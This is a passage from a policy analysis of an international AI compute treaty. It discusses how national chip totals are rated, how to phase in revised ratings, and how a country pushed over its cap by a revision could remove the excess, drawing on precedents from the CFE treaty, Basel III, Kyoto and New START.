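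This conversion hides most of the information an AI treaty would need. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second and an H20 about 44 trillion, so 1 EFLOPS could be 14,900 H100s or 22,700 H20s. Together, those H100s would perform 4.4 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H20s, but the H20s would have 1.8 times the memory bandwidth. There might also be no AI chips, since the glossary in MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) equates 1 EFLOPS with about 500,000 mainstream server processors.

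The published figures may not all use the same precision. The MIIT plan doesn't specify one. A Shenzhen plan published by CNStock uses 32-bit operations for general computing, 16-bit for AI and 64-bit for supercomputers.

Three Chinese news reports put the country's AI computing power ("intelligent computing power" in official reports) at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 (Huanqiu, *尺素金声*, 2025), 788 EFLOPS six months later (Huanqiu, *2025中国算力大会*, 2025), and 1,882 EFLOPS by March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). None of the three gives the numerical precision of its figure.

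In 16-bit operations, the latest figure would equal 1.9 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for the chips inside China. In ordinary 32-bit operations it would equal 28 million, which makes little sense. But the 2024 figure can't be a complete 16-bit count, because it would equal only 91,000 H100s, and China had already bought about 116,000 H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed.

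So a change of precision may explain part of the almost ninefold rise in the first half of 2025. China certainly also installed new chips in those months, and the government's national survey of computing power as of 31 March 2025 could have made the count more complete. Nobody can tell from the published totals how much each of these added.

The Chinese government knows more about its installed chips than outsiders do. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), a notice about the city's computing-power survey, required companies to report the number of chips at each facility and the share made in China. It also forbade them to disclose the data to anyone else. China could probably build a treaty register faster than outsiders could build one for it, but other treaty members would need access to the entries, and sharing them would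 be a big change from current practice.

### Keeping corrections and revisions apart

A treaty's records should show separately how much of a change in a country's total came from a corrected count and how much from new ratings. Suppose Country B has declared 5.0 million domestic chips rated 0.6 and 1.0 million imported chips rated 1.0, and inspectors find another 400,000 domestic chips just as members raise the domestic rating to 0.8.

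| Step | Domestic chips | Their rating | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original declaration | 5.0m | 0.6 | 4.00m |
| Corrected count | 5.4m | 0.6 | 4.24m |
| New rating | 5.4m | 0.8 | 5.32m |

Of the increase of 1.32 million units, 0.24 million came from chips B hadn't declared. If B reported only the first and last totals, it could blame the whole increase on the revision and ask for relief. Other members could also exploit the confusion by calling a new rating the correction of an error, so that B got no time to adjust.

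The order of the steps affects how much each one adds. If members applied the new rating first, the revision would add 1.00 million units and the correction 0.32 million. The treaty should specify the order, and correcting the count first makes more sense because it shows whether B was within its cap under the rules that applied at the time. B was within its cap, with 4.24 million units against a limit of 4.5 million, but it had still filed a false register.

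Corrections to the shared table of specifications, such as a speed that the manufacturer had understated, need their own entries.

Epoch AI's practice of dating each change and explaining its cause is a good model. For the TPUs, Epoch AI also gave the changes in both units and capacity, so readers could see that the mix had been wrong. Under the stricter Shanghai notice, companies normally can't change data they have filed. That discourages manipulation but could leave honest mistakes in place. A treaty could allow corrections at any time if the original entry stays visible beside the new one.

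## How long should the change from old to new ratings take?

A transition period spreads a revision's effect over several years, so a country pushed over its cap can comply mostly by not replacing chips as they wear out. For a country in B's position, about four years from announcement to full effect looks reasonable. Weapons and banking regulators have taken three to ten years to make comparable changes, though the banking regulators postponed several of their deadlines.

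### The parts of a transition

Members have to decide when to announce the new ratings, which chips count as already installed, how long countries report under both sets of ratings, and how quickly the new ratings replace the old ones. The table shows one possible timetable, assuming that country B keeps the same chips under its cap of 4.5 million units.

| Date | What happens | B's total |
|---|---|---|
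| 1 January 2029 | Members announce the new ratings, and chips installed after this date get them immediately | 4.0m |
| During 2029 | Countries report totals under both sets of ratings | 4.0m (5.0m under the new ratings) |
| 1 January 2030 | Installed chips move a quarter of the way | 4.25m |
| 1 January 2031 | Half of the way | 4.5m |
| 1 January 2032 | Three quarters of the way | 4.75m |
| 1 January 2033 | Full effect | 5.0m |

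The year of double reporting lets inspectors find mistakes in the registers and the table of specifications before they affect anyone's compliance. Bank regulators used a similar trial period on a larger scale for the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its assets, unweighted for risk. The Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) scheduled a "parallel run" from 2013 to 2017, with final adjustments in the first half of 2017 and a binding rule from 2018.

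Chips shouldn't need four years, because recalculating their ratings from a good register is only arithmetic. One year would cover about four of the 90-day register updates in the MIRI draft, and is about three times the 120 days the draft allows for the initial declaration of clusters. Members should probably limit adjustments during that year to correcting errors, because otherwise each government would use the time to reopen the choice of metric.

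### Country B over four years

During the phase-in, an installed chip's rating is a mixture of the old and the new:

r(t) = (1 − w) × r_old + w × r_new

The weight w rises from 0 to 1. Keeping it at 0 would be permanent grandfathering, and setting it to 1 on the first day would be a full recount. With four equal yearly steps, the rating of B's domestic chips rises by 0.05 a year, from 0.60 to 0.80.

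B is under its cap in 2030, exactly at it in 2031 and 0.25 million units over it on 1 January 2032. It therefore has until that date, two years after the first step and three after the announcement, to make its first cuts.

A country's total rises in proportion to w, so it reaches its cap when

w = headroom under the old ratings / increase caused by the revision.

This is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 for B and 1.0 / 1.2 = 0.83 for A. A therefore goes over its cap of 11.0 million only at the last step, when its total rises from 10.9 million to 11.2 million.

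### How long B would need

To stay within its cap, by January 2032 B has to have retired about 333,000 domestic chips without replacing them. By January 2033 the total rises to 625,000, an eighth of its domestic chips. If their ages are evenly spread and each lasts eight years, 625,000 wear out every year anyway, so B could comply by skipping one year's replacements. If they last five years, it would need to skip less than eight months of replacements.

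A young fleet makes this harder. Suppose B's purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year until it approached its cap. If chips last five years, an eighth of B's would reach the end of their lives about 2.8 years after the announcement, well before the new ratings took full effect. With an eight-year life, that would take about 5.7 years, and B would have to switch off working chips unless members extended the transition to six years.

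But a longer transition leaves more computing power uncounted. Under the four-step timetable, B's total is too low by 0.75 million units in 2030, 0.5 million in 2031 and 0.25 million in 2032, which adds up to 1.5 million unit-years. Eight yearly steps would raise that to 3.5 million. Keeping the old ratings until 2033 and then switching all at once would give 3.0 million, twice as much as the four-step timetable, which also ends in 2033. It would also let B put off every decision until the last moment.

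New kinds of chip will keep arriving, and members may want to revise the metric again before the first change is complete. The treaty should specify how the two changes combine. Suppose that in 2031, when B's domestic chips are at 0.70, members decide the figure should be 0.82 rather than 0.80. If they restarted the four-year period from 0.70, the chips would be at 0.76 in January 2033 instead of 0.80, so raising the target slightly would have slowed the increase. It would be better to let the original steps continue and phase in the extra 0.02 separately.

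### Preventing a rush to install

If the cut-off for installed chips came a year after the announcement, B could spend 2029 filling its headroom with domestic chips at the old rating, as it might before a grandfathering cut-off. This would be unwise if B expected the steps to happen on time, because its total would jump to about 4.8 million in January 2030, already over the cap, and it would eventually have to retire nearly 1.5 million chips instead of 625,000. But if B expected a postponement or special treatment, it might well buy the chips anyway.

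A cut-off on the announcement date removes the discount for late buyers. A domestic chip that B installs in March 2029 counts for 0.8 immediately, so B gains nothing by hurrying.

When the Basel Committee tightened the definition of bank capital in 2010, it phased out old instruments gradually. In general, only instruments issued before 12 September 2010, the date of the announcement, qualified for the phase-out. Its *Transitional arrangements* also treat a material change to an old instrument's terms as a new issue, so a bank can't rewrite a contract to prolong its old status.

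This cut-off has a weakness because governments negotiate each revision and so know about it long before its announcement. Members could instead set the cut-off at the date of the first formal proposal, or freeze additions while they negotiate. Under a freeze, countries could replace chips of the affected types one for one but couldn't add more.

Even a three-month freeze can be a serious setback for countries far below their caps, because their stocks may be growing fast. Members could exempt any country that would stay well below its cap under both sets of ratings. The freeze should also lapse automatically after a few months, because otherwise a country could hold back its rivals by proposing one new metric after another.

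### The CFE's 40 months

The CFE Treaty reduced forces in stages and kept the counting rules fixed. According to the treaty text published by the FCDO, each country had to complete at least 25% of its required reductions in each category within 16 months of entry into force, 60% within 28 months and all of them within 40 months. The intermediate deadlines let the other members see early whether a country was serious about making its reductions.

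The treaty also guarded against manipulation in the two years between signature and entry into force. Each country had to cut at least the difference between its planned maximum and its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever holdings were greater. A country with 1,000 tanks at signature, 1,200 at entry into force and a maximum of 800 would have had to remove 400, so adding tanks between the two dates only increased the number it had to remove. Destroyed equipment counted toward the reduction only if it had been in the treaty area at signature, which stopped countries from bringing in old tanks from elsewhere and scrapping those.

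For the first 120 days after entry into force, while members were checking each other's declared holdings, a country could carry out reductions at no more than two sites at once. After that, the limit was 20 sites.

Countries spent much of the 40 months on physical work. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* allowed several ways to destroy a tank. A country could cut up the gun and sections of the hull and turret, blow the tank up with charges in specified places, or drop a heavy steel wrecking ball on it until the hull had cracked in at least three places. It could also convert a limited number of tanks into bulldozers, fire engines or other civilian vehicles.

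An operator can switch off a data centre in an afternoon, and shredding chips is much easier than cutting up tanks. The reason to allow a long transition for chips is the value of the computing power a country would lose, so the 40 months allowed for tanks is only a loose guide.

The CFE's three stages are still a useful alternative to the phase-in formula. Members could apply B's new ratings in full in January 2030 and let B eliminate its excess of 0.5 million units on the CFE's schedule. B would have to retire about 156,000 domestic chips by month 16, 375,000 by month 28 and 625,000 by month 40. Under the formula, B could wait two years before retiring any chips but would have to finish by month 36. The CFE's method makes B's published total correct from the start, but it leaves B openly over its cap for more than three years, which B's government may find harder to accept than a temporary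 rating.

### How banks re-rate what they already own

Bank capital rules are a closer match to re-rating. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital banks need to absorb losses. A bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results, much as a compute treaty would multiply chips by ratings. Its capital must be at least 8% of this total, so a bank with $8 billion of capital can have no more than $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. When regulators raise a risk weight, the total rises even if the bank has bought nothing.

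The committee's treatment of shares uses almost the same formula as B. The Basel Committee's *Transition* (2020) starts the risk weight for most shareholdings at 100% in January 2023 and adds 30 percentage points at the end of each year for five years, up to 250%. A $100 million holding counts as $100 million at first, then $130 million, and eventually $250 million. For speculative unlisted shares, the yearly step is 60 points, which takes the weight to 400%. The text does not distinguish shares bought before 2023 from those bought after. National supervisors can require the full weights from the start.

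The "output floor" applies to large banks that calculate risk weights with their own models. It keeps their total risk-weighted assets from falling below a set percentage of what the Basel Committee's standard method would give. The committee's *Transitional arrangements* raise that percentage from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. Suppose a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of $76 billion and the standard method gives $140 billion.

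| From 1 January | Floor | Minimum total | Total the bank must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | $70.0bn | $76.0bn |
| 2024 | 55% | $77.0bn | $77.0bn |
| 2025 | 60% | $84.0bn | $84.0bn |
| 2026 | 65% | $91.0bn | $91.0bn |
| 2027 | 70% | $98.0bn | $98.0bn |
| 2028 | 72.5% | $101.5bn | $101.5bn |

During the phase-in, a supervisor may also limit the increase to 25% of the bank's own figure, which would hold this bank at $95 billion in 2027. The same limit wouldn't lower B's total, which rises by exactly 25%.

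The first step does not constrain this bank, and the same was true of most banks. Risk.net's *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports committee figures showing that the full floor would constrain almost a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021.

The committee allowed more time for old capital instruments, mostly hybrids of debt and shares, that had counted as capital before 2010 but didn't meet the new definition. In 2013 a bank could count at most 90% of the amount it had outstanding at the start of that year, and the limit then fell by ten percentage points a year until it reached zero in 2022.

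The limit applied to the total in each class of capital, not to each instrument. A bank with $100 million of old instruments in 2013 could count up to $50 million in 2017. If it had repaid half of them by then, the remaining $50 million counted in full.

A compute treaty could copy this to avoid penalizing members for replacing old chips. Under an ordinary phase-in, an old domestic chip in B counts for 0.7 in 2031 and an identical new one for 0.8, so B loses headroom whenever it replaces one. Members could instead calculate B's total under the new ratings and subtract a discount that starts at 1.0 million units and shrinks by 0.25 million at each step. In 2031 B's total would still be 5.0 − 0.5 = 4.5 million, as under the ordinary phase-in, but replacing an old chip with an identical one would no longer change it. If the discount didn't depend on how many old chips were left, inspectors wouldn't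 need to know when B had installed each chip.

Basel's timetables are probably too long to copy. The Basel Committee wanted banks to meet the new standards by keeping profits and raising capital while they continued to lend. A bank can raise its limit this way, but a country can't raise its compute cap by waiting. A ten-year transition would also outlast most AI chips.

### Deadlines that slip

The output floor was due to start in January 2022 and reach 72.5% in 2027. In March 2020, the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020) delayed both dates by a year so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on the pandemic.

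Since then, individual governments have added further delays, often because they were waiting for each other. Britain moved its start from January 2025 to July 2025, then to January 2026 and then to January 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), the British regulator's final rules, attributes the latest delay to uncertainty about other countries' plans and concern for competitiveness and growth. According to Investment Executive, Canada gave a similar reason in February 2025 when it paused its remaining floor increases indefinitely, and it promised banks at least two years' notice before resuming them.

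They were mostly waiting for the United States. American regulators proposed their version in March 2026 without a deadline. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) warned in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that this would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get resources to prepare. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

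Most governments did act eventually. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reports that about 75% of member jurisdictions have adopted the final standards or will shortly. But the committee's decisions have no legal force, so governments could postpone the rules without breaching a legal obligation. A compute treaty could bind its members to fixed dates, although the United States and China would be more tempted than bank regulators to wait for each other to act first.

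Pressure to postpone will probably be greatest just before the steps that begin to burden a member. The timetable demands little of B in 2030 and 2031, but B will have a strong reason to ask for a delay before January 2032. The treaty should therefore make each step take effect automatically unless the members vote to stop it, so that B would have to persuade the others and couldn't get a delay just by blocking a decision.

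Britain's delay also suggests that keeping the end date fixed can limit the damage when a start date slips. According to A&O Shearman's *UK delays the implementation of Basel 3.1* (2025), the regulator shortened the transitional periods so that full implementation would still come in January 2030. If B's first step slipped from 2030 to 2031 and the end date stayed at 2033, three equal steps would take its total to 4.33 million, 4.67 million and 5.0 million. B would still go over its cap in January 2032, as it would have under the original timetable.

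## What happens when the revision alone puts a country over its cap?

Country B could exceed its cap without buying any chips if the transition is too short or if members switch to the new ratings in one step. Members could record this as an excess that B must remove by a fixed date and forbid B to add chips until then. They should probably treat it as a violation only if B misses the deadline or adds chips before it. B has several ways to remove the excess, and the least burdensome tend to be the easiest to reverse.

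If B's new ratings apply in full and its cap stays at 4.5 million units, its total of 5.0 million units exceeds the cap by 0.5 million, equivalent to 625,000 domestic chips. Rescaling the caps could shrink this excess.

### Which part of the excess did the revision cause?

A country can be over its cap for more than one reason, so members need a rule for separating them. Take the chips on the country's register on the day members announce the revision. Let S be their total under the old ratings, S′ their total under the new ones, and C the cap. If S′ is above the cap, the excess caused by a revision that raises the country's total is

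X = S′ − max(C, S)

For B this is 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5 million units. The "max" matters only if the country was already over its cap under the old ratings, in which case it shouldn't get relief for that earlier excess.

The country is responsible for any excess beyond X. If B installs another 100,000 domestic chips after the announcement, its total rises to 5.08 million units and it is responsible for the extra 0.08 million. The same rule applies to hidden chips. In the earlier example, inspectors found 400,000 undeclared domestic chips, which brought B's total to 5.32 million. Since the formula counts only registered chips, relief would cover 0.5 million units of the excess but not the other 0.32 million. This would give governments a good reason to declare all their chips before a revision.

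### The case for and against calling it a violation

Without a special clause, B would probably be in breach. B can argue that it complied the day before the revision and has done nothing since. The other members can reply that B joined a treaty that allows revisions and is able to comply with this one. International law excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation, but B only has to switch off some chips.

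Under the MIRI draft, if the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Scher and colleagues count sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware as protective actions, though only as a last resort against attempts to build superintelligence. The United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as it could block a new metric, but a smaller country couldn't.

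Kyoto's members adopted a strict rule, Decision 27/CMP.1, in 2005. Countries could keep buying allowances for 100 days after the deadline for experts to finish reviewing emissions from the period's last year. A country still over its limit then lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and lost the right to sell allowances.

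The penalty was the same whatever had caused the excess. In the earlier example, better farm data put a country 13.8 units over its fixed allowance. If it had bought no extra units, it would have lost 17.9 units from its next allowance, even though it had cut emissions by the promised 8%.

For B, the same rule would be much harsher, because its chips would still be there in the next period. A deduction of 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 million units would lower its cap to 3.85 million. To meet that cap from 5.0 million, B would have to remove 1.44 million domestic chips, or 29% of them. The extra 100 days would help only if another country had headroom to sell, and Country A has none because the revision put it over its cap too.

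If members punish countries for exceeding their caps only because the metric changed, they should expect few revisions. If B had a veto, it would block any metric that hurt it. Even countries that gained from one revision might oppose it, for fear that the next would hurt them.

If the treaty excuses the excess permanently and lets B replace chips as they wear out, B's real cap becomes 5.0 million units, 11% higher than the one it agreed to. Three revisions with the same effect would put B 37% above its original cap. Other governments would conclude that they can gain extra capacity by owning chips the current metric underrates.

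A temporary limit that can only fall avoids most of this. It would start at B's total of 5.0 million units and fall whenever that total fell. If B retired 200,000 domestic chips, the limit would drop to 4.84 million, and B couldn't replace them with new ones. By the final date, the limit would have to reach 4.5 million.

### How Russia got three more years

The members of the CFE Treaty gave Russia a temporary limit of this kind in 1996. The treaty set overall ceilings on equipment and further limits within a "flank zone" that included northern Europe, the eastern Balkans and the Caucasus. According to Simonet, the negotiators wanted the flank limits to prevent local build-ups and encircling manoeuvres. By the November 1995 deadline, Russia had met its overall limits but not its flank limits, according to Walkling's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*.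 It was fighting in Chechnya and struggling to absorb forces withdrawn from Central and Eastern Europe.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flank limits | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Russia's holdings in the original zone, January 1996 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Limits for the original zone from 31 May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |

The agreement revised a zone, and each tank still counted as one tank. Russia's excess hadn't come from a change in how members counted, so the case is a precedent for dealing with an excess, but it doesn't show how a re-rating causes one.

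Members of the CFE Treaty took parts of Russia and Ukraine out of the flank zone and kept the original limits for the smaller zone. Russia had until 31 May 1999 to comply. Until then, it had to keep its holdings in the old zone at or below their January 1996 levels, accept more inspections and report its equipment more often, according to the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997).

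By the new deadline, Russia had to cut only 97 tanks, 697 armoured vehicles and 22 pieces of artillery from the old zone, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996). That was 16% of its excess tanks, 23% of its excess armoured vehicles and 3% of its excess artillery. It could make the rest legal by keeping enough equipment in the areas removed from the zone.

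Under the agreement, the extension gave no country that had been within the limits on 1 January 1996 the right to exceed them, according to the French text published by the Bundestag. A compute treaty could copy this safeguard by limiting relief to countries that the revision had put over their caps, so that others couldn't use it to expand.

The United States also maintained that Russia was still legally over its limits while the freeze was provisionally in force. Members of a compute treaty could use the same ambiguity by agreeing to take no action against B for a few years without conceding that it had a right to the extra chips.

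Russia began complaining about the flank limits in early 1993, and the agreement entered into force in May 1997. A similar delay in granting relief under a compute treaty would take up most of the working life of a chip that lasts five years. The agreement also worried Russia's neighbours Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, which feared that Moscow would use it to justify keeping forces on their territory. The US Senate demanded assurances for them before it approved the agreement.

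Even with the new deadline, Russia exceeded the flank limits again in late 1999, during the second Chechen war. The updated treaty that members signed that November gave Russia a higher ceiling for armoured vehicles in the zone.

### Six ways to deal with half a million units

B could use any of the remedies in the table, or combine several. The chip numbers are for using only one remedy, on domestic chips. B could instead remove 500,000 imported chips, which count for 1.0 each. Members have little reason to care which chips it gives up.

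| Remedy | Domestic chips affected | What inspectors check | How B could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver until a set date | None until the date | The register | No change to reverse |
| Ban on additions | 625,000 retire without replacement | New chips and the disposal of old ones | By buying new chips |
| Sealed shutdown | 625,000 | Seals, cameras and power meters | By breaking the seals, within days |
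| Modification to a rating of 0.6 | 2.5 million | The alteration and its effect on performance | Within days, or never, depending on the method |
| Transfer abroad | 625,000 | Serial numbers, location and users | By shipping the chips back, within weeks |
| Supervised destruction | 625,000 | The destruction itself | By buying new chips |

A waiver requires nothing of B at first and leaves all the excess computing power in use. It makes sense mainly as a short grace period in which B prepares another remedy.

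A ban on adding chips is almost as easy for a country with an old fleet. As in the transition, B could close the gap in about a year if its chips last eight years and their ages are evenly spread. With a young fleet, it could need more than five years and would have to find a faster way to close the gap. Members could soften the ban by allowing B one new domestic chip for every two it retires, which would double the time. Inspectors would have to watch deliveries, and also disposals, because a chip that B reports as worn out might still work.

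#### Switching chips off

Sealed shutdown is the quickest way to get B under its cap without destroying anything valuable. The MIRI draft already provides for inspectors or other approved methods to verify continuously that chips are off. But if a national cap copied the draft's rule that chips count until they are certified as destroyed, switching them off wouldn't lower B's total. The treaty would then need a separate category for sealed chips.

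New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Members could similarly give B two limits during the relief period, 4.5 million units in operation and 5.0 million in all.

Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it is doing. For a sealed rack, a meter only has to show whether the rack draws any power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state could defeat attempts to classify workloads by measures such as power use, but they think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. The power sensors that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would need more research before they could reliably check a chip's declared work.

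The scale looks manageable as well. In racks of 72, B's 625,000 chips would fill about 8,700 racks. International nuclear inspectors already have more than 23,000 seals in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. If each chip and its share of the cooling used about a kilowatt, B's electricity demand would fall by about 625 megawatts, and its grid operator would almost certainly notice.

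However, B could break the seals and have the chips running again within days. Inspectors would notice, but the other members would have little time to respond. They could ask B to store the chips away from any data centre, or in another country, though moving them would add expense and, under the MIRI draft, require 14 days' notice.

Sealed chips could also serve as spares. Whenever a running chip failed, B could have it destroyed under supervision and unseal a replacement. If the chips' ages were evenly spread and each chip lasted eight years, all 625,000 sealed chips would be back in use after a year, and B would have destroyed only chips that no longer worked. On average, about 312,500 chips would have sat idle during that year.

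#### Altering, exporting or destroying them

Modifying chips keeps them running but involves many more of them. The number B has to modify is its excess divided by the reduction in each chip's rating. Bringing a domestic chip from 0.8 back to 0.6 saves 0.2 units, so B would have to modify 0.5 million / 0.2 = 2.5 million chips, half of its domestic fleet.

Slowing the links between groups of chips is the most practical modification proposed so far. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still be used to answer users' questions, but not efficiently as part of a large training run. B's 2.5 million chips would make about 19,500 groups, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody restored fast links between them.

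How well this remedy works depends on why members revised the metric. Slower links address the problem if members were worried about large training runs, but if they were worried about the number of AI agents a country can run, B's altered chips might be nearly as worrying as before. The new rating should therefore come from the treaty's metric, and B shouldn't get a discount just for having changed something.

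Transferring the chips abroad appeals to B because B can sell them. But it doesn't reduce the world's computing power, and it works only if a country with 0.5 million units of headroom wants the chips. If the cap counts chips by location, B could also comply by selling them to a foreign data centre, and keep using them by renting them back over the internet. Members could prevent this by counting the chips towards the user's total, or by forbidding B to rent them during the relief period.

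Supervised destruction is the most reliable remedy and the most wasteful. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could salvage parts without the technical body's permission. Even if B's used chips were worth only $5,000 each, destroying 625,000 would cost it $3.1 billion. If a later revision lowered the rating again, B could return sealed chips to service but would have to replace destroyed ones.

The best package for B is probably an immediate ban on adding chips, combined with sealing enough existing ones to bring the total for its running chips down to 4.5 million units. B would then destroy only chips that have worn out or are still sealed when the relief ends.

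### The tubes and bombers Russia wouldn't accept

New START shows how a reversible modification can lead to a long dispute. The United States met the treaty's limits partly by converting 56 Trident launch tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted. When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia said it couldn't confirm that the converted tubes and bombers could no longer be used for nuclear weapons.

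As Podvig (2018) understood it in *New START controversies*, the Americans converted the tubes by taking out the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. A navy could undo both steps. The United States argued that the treaty didn't require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes stayed disabled.

Each side could cite the text in its favor. A country had to convert its weapons so that the other side could confirm the result, and it might have to demonstrate its method. But the other side had no right to reject that method, according to the Congressional Research Service. Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point. He became less sure after reading the protocol's list of procedures, because a country could choose any of them.

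START I had left much less room for argument. To take launch tubes out of the count, a country had to cut the whole missile section out of the submarine. Podvig recalls that Russia had complained about the cost of such procedures, which was one reason New START didn't prescribe them in detail. Cheaper conversions saved both countries money, but they were easier to undo and therefore harder to trust.

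Whether the United States complied depended on the disputed weapons. One U.S. State Department data set lists 454 land-based missile launchers, 280 submarine tubes and 66 nuclear bombers, for a total of exactly the 800 the treaty allowed. Adding the 97 converted tubes and bombers would have put the country 12% over the limit, about as far over as B.

In 2017, the two governments considered a joint statement that they had agreed to disagree, but they did not issue one. Bugos (2023) reports in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* that when Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, its foreign ministry accused the United States of a "material breach". The U.S. State Department (2023) called Russia's claims about the conversions false.

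Members of a compute treaty could avoid some of this by agreeing on a procedure for each chip model before anyone uses it. New START also had useful rules for reversible changes. A country had to base converted bombers separately from nuclear bombers of the same type, unless both sides agreed otherwise. Russia could also make up to six re-inspections in total of four submarines that the United States had converted to carry cruise missiles. Countries could similarly keep altered chips in separate buildings and allow surprise checks for as long as the chips kept the lower rating.

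### Would the country leave instead?

Under the terms of a treaty like the MIRI draft, B would lose far more by leaving than by giving up 625,000 chips. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The other members could still act against it afterwards. But these terms deter B only if it expects the other members to enforce them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is hard to imagine anyone making the United States or China surrender its data centres.

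Canada's departure from the Kyoto Protocol shows that a government may leave a treaty rather than pay for exceeding its limit. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, when it was far over its allowance, and left a year later, before any penalty could apply. Its environment minister said that complying would mean sending other countries about C$14 billion. Canada had a weaker excuse than B would, because its excess came from rising emissions and B's would come only from the revision.

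The conversion dispute probably did much less to end Russia's participation in New START than the war in Ukraine and poor relations with Washington. Bugos quotes two analysts, Heather Williams and Andrey Baklitskiy, who blamed those two causes. Russia had complained about the conversions for years while staying in the treaty. Still, Moscow could use the complaint when it wanted a legal argument for suspending its participation.

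A country could make a similar argument for withdrawing if a revision put it alone over its cap, and the argument would be stronger if its rivals had proposed the metric. Compromise is also harder in this case. When A and B are both over their caps, each needs the other's consent to relief, so they can trade. If only B is over, it needs A's consent but has none to offer in return, and A may refuse or demand something unrelated. Withdrawal is therefore probably more likely when a revision puts only one country over its cap, although the general state of relations is likely to matter more.

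Members can reduce the risk by voting on the revision and the relief together. B would then know, before deciding whether to use its veto, how long it has to remove the 0.5 million units and whether it may seal the chips instead of destroying them.
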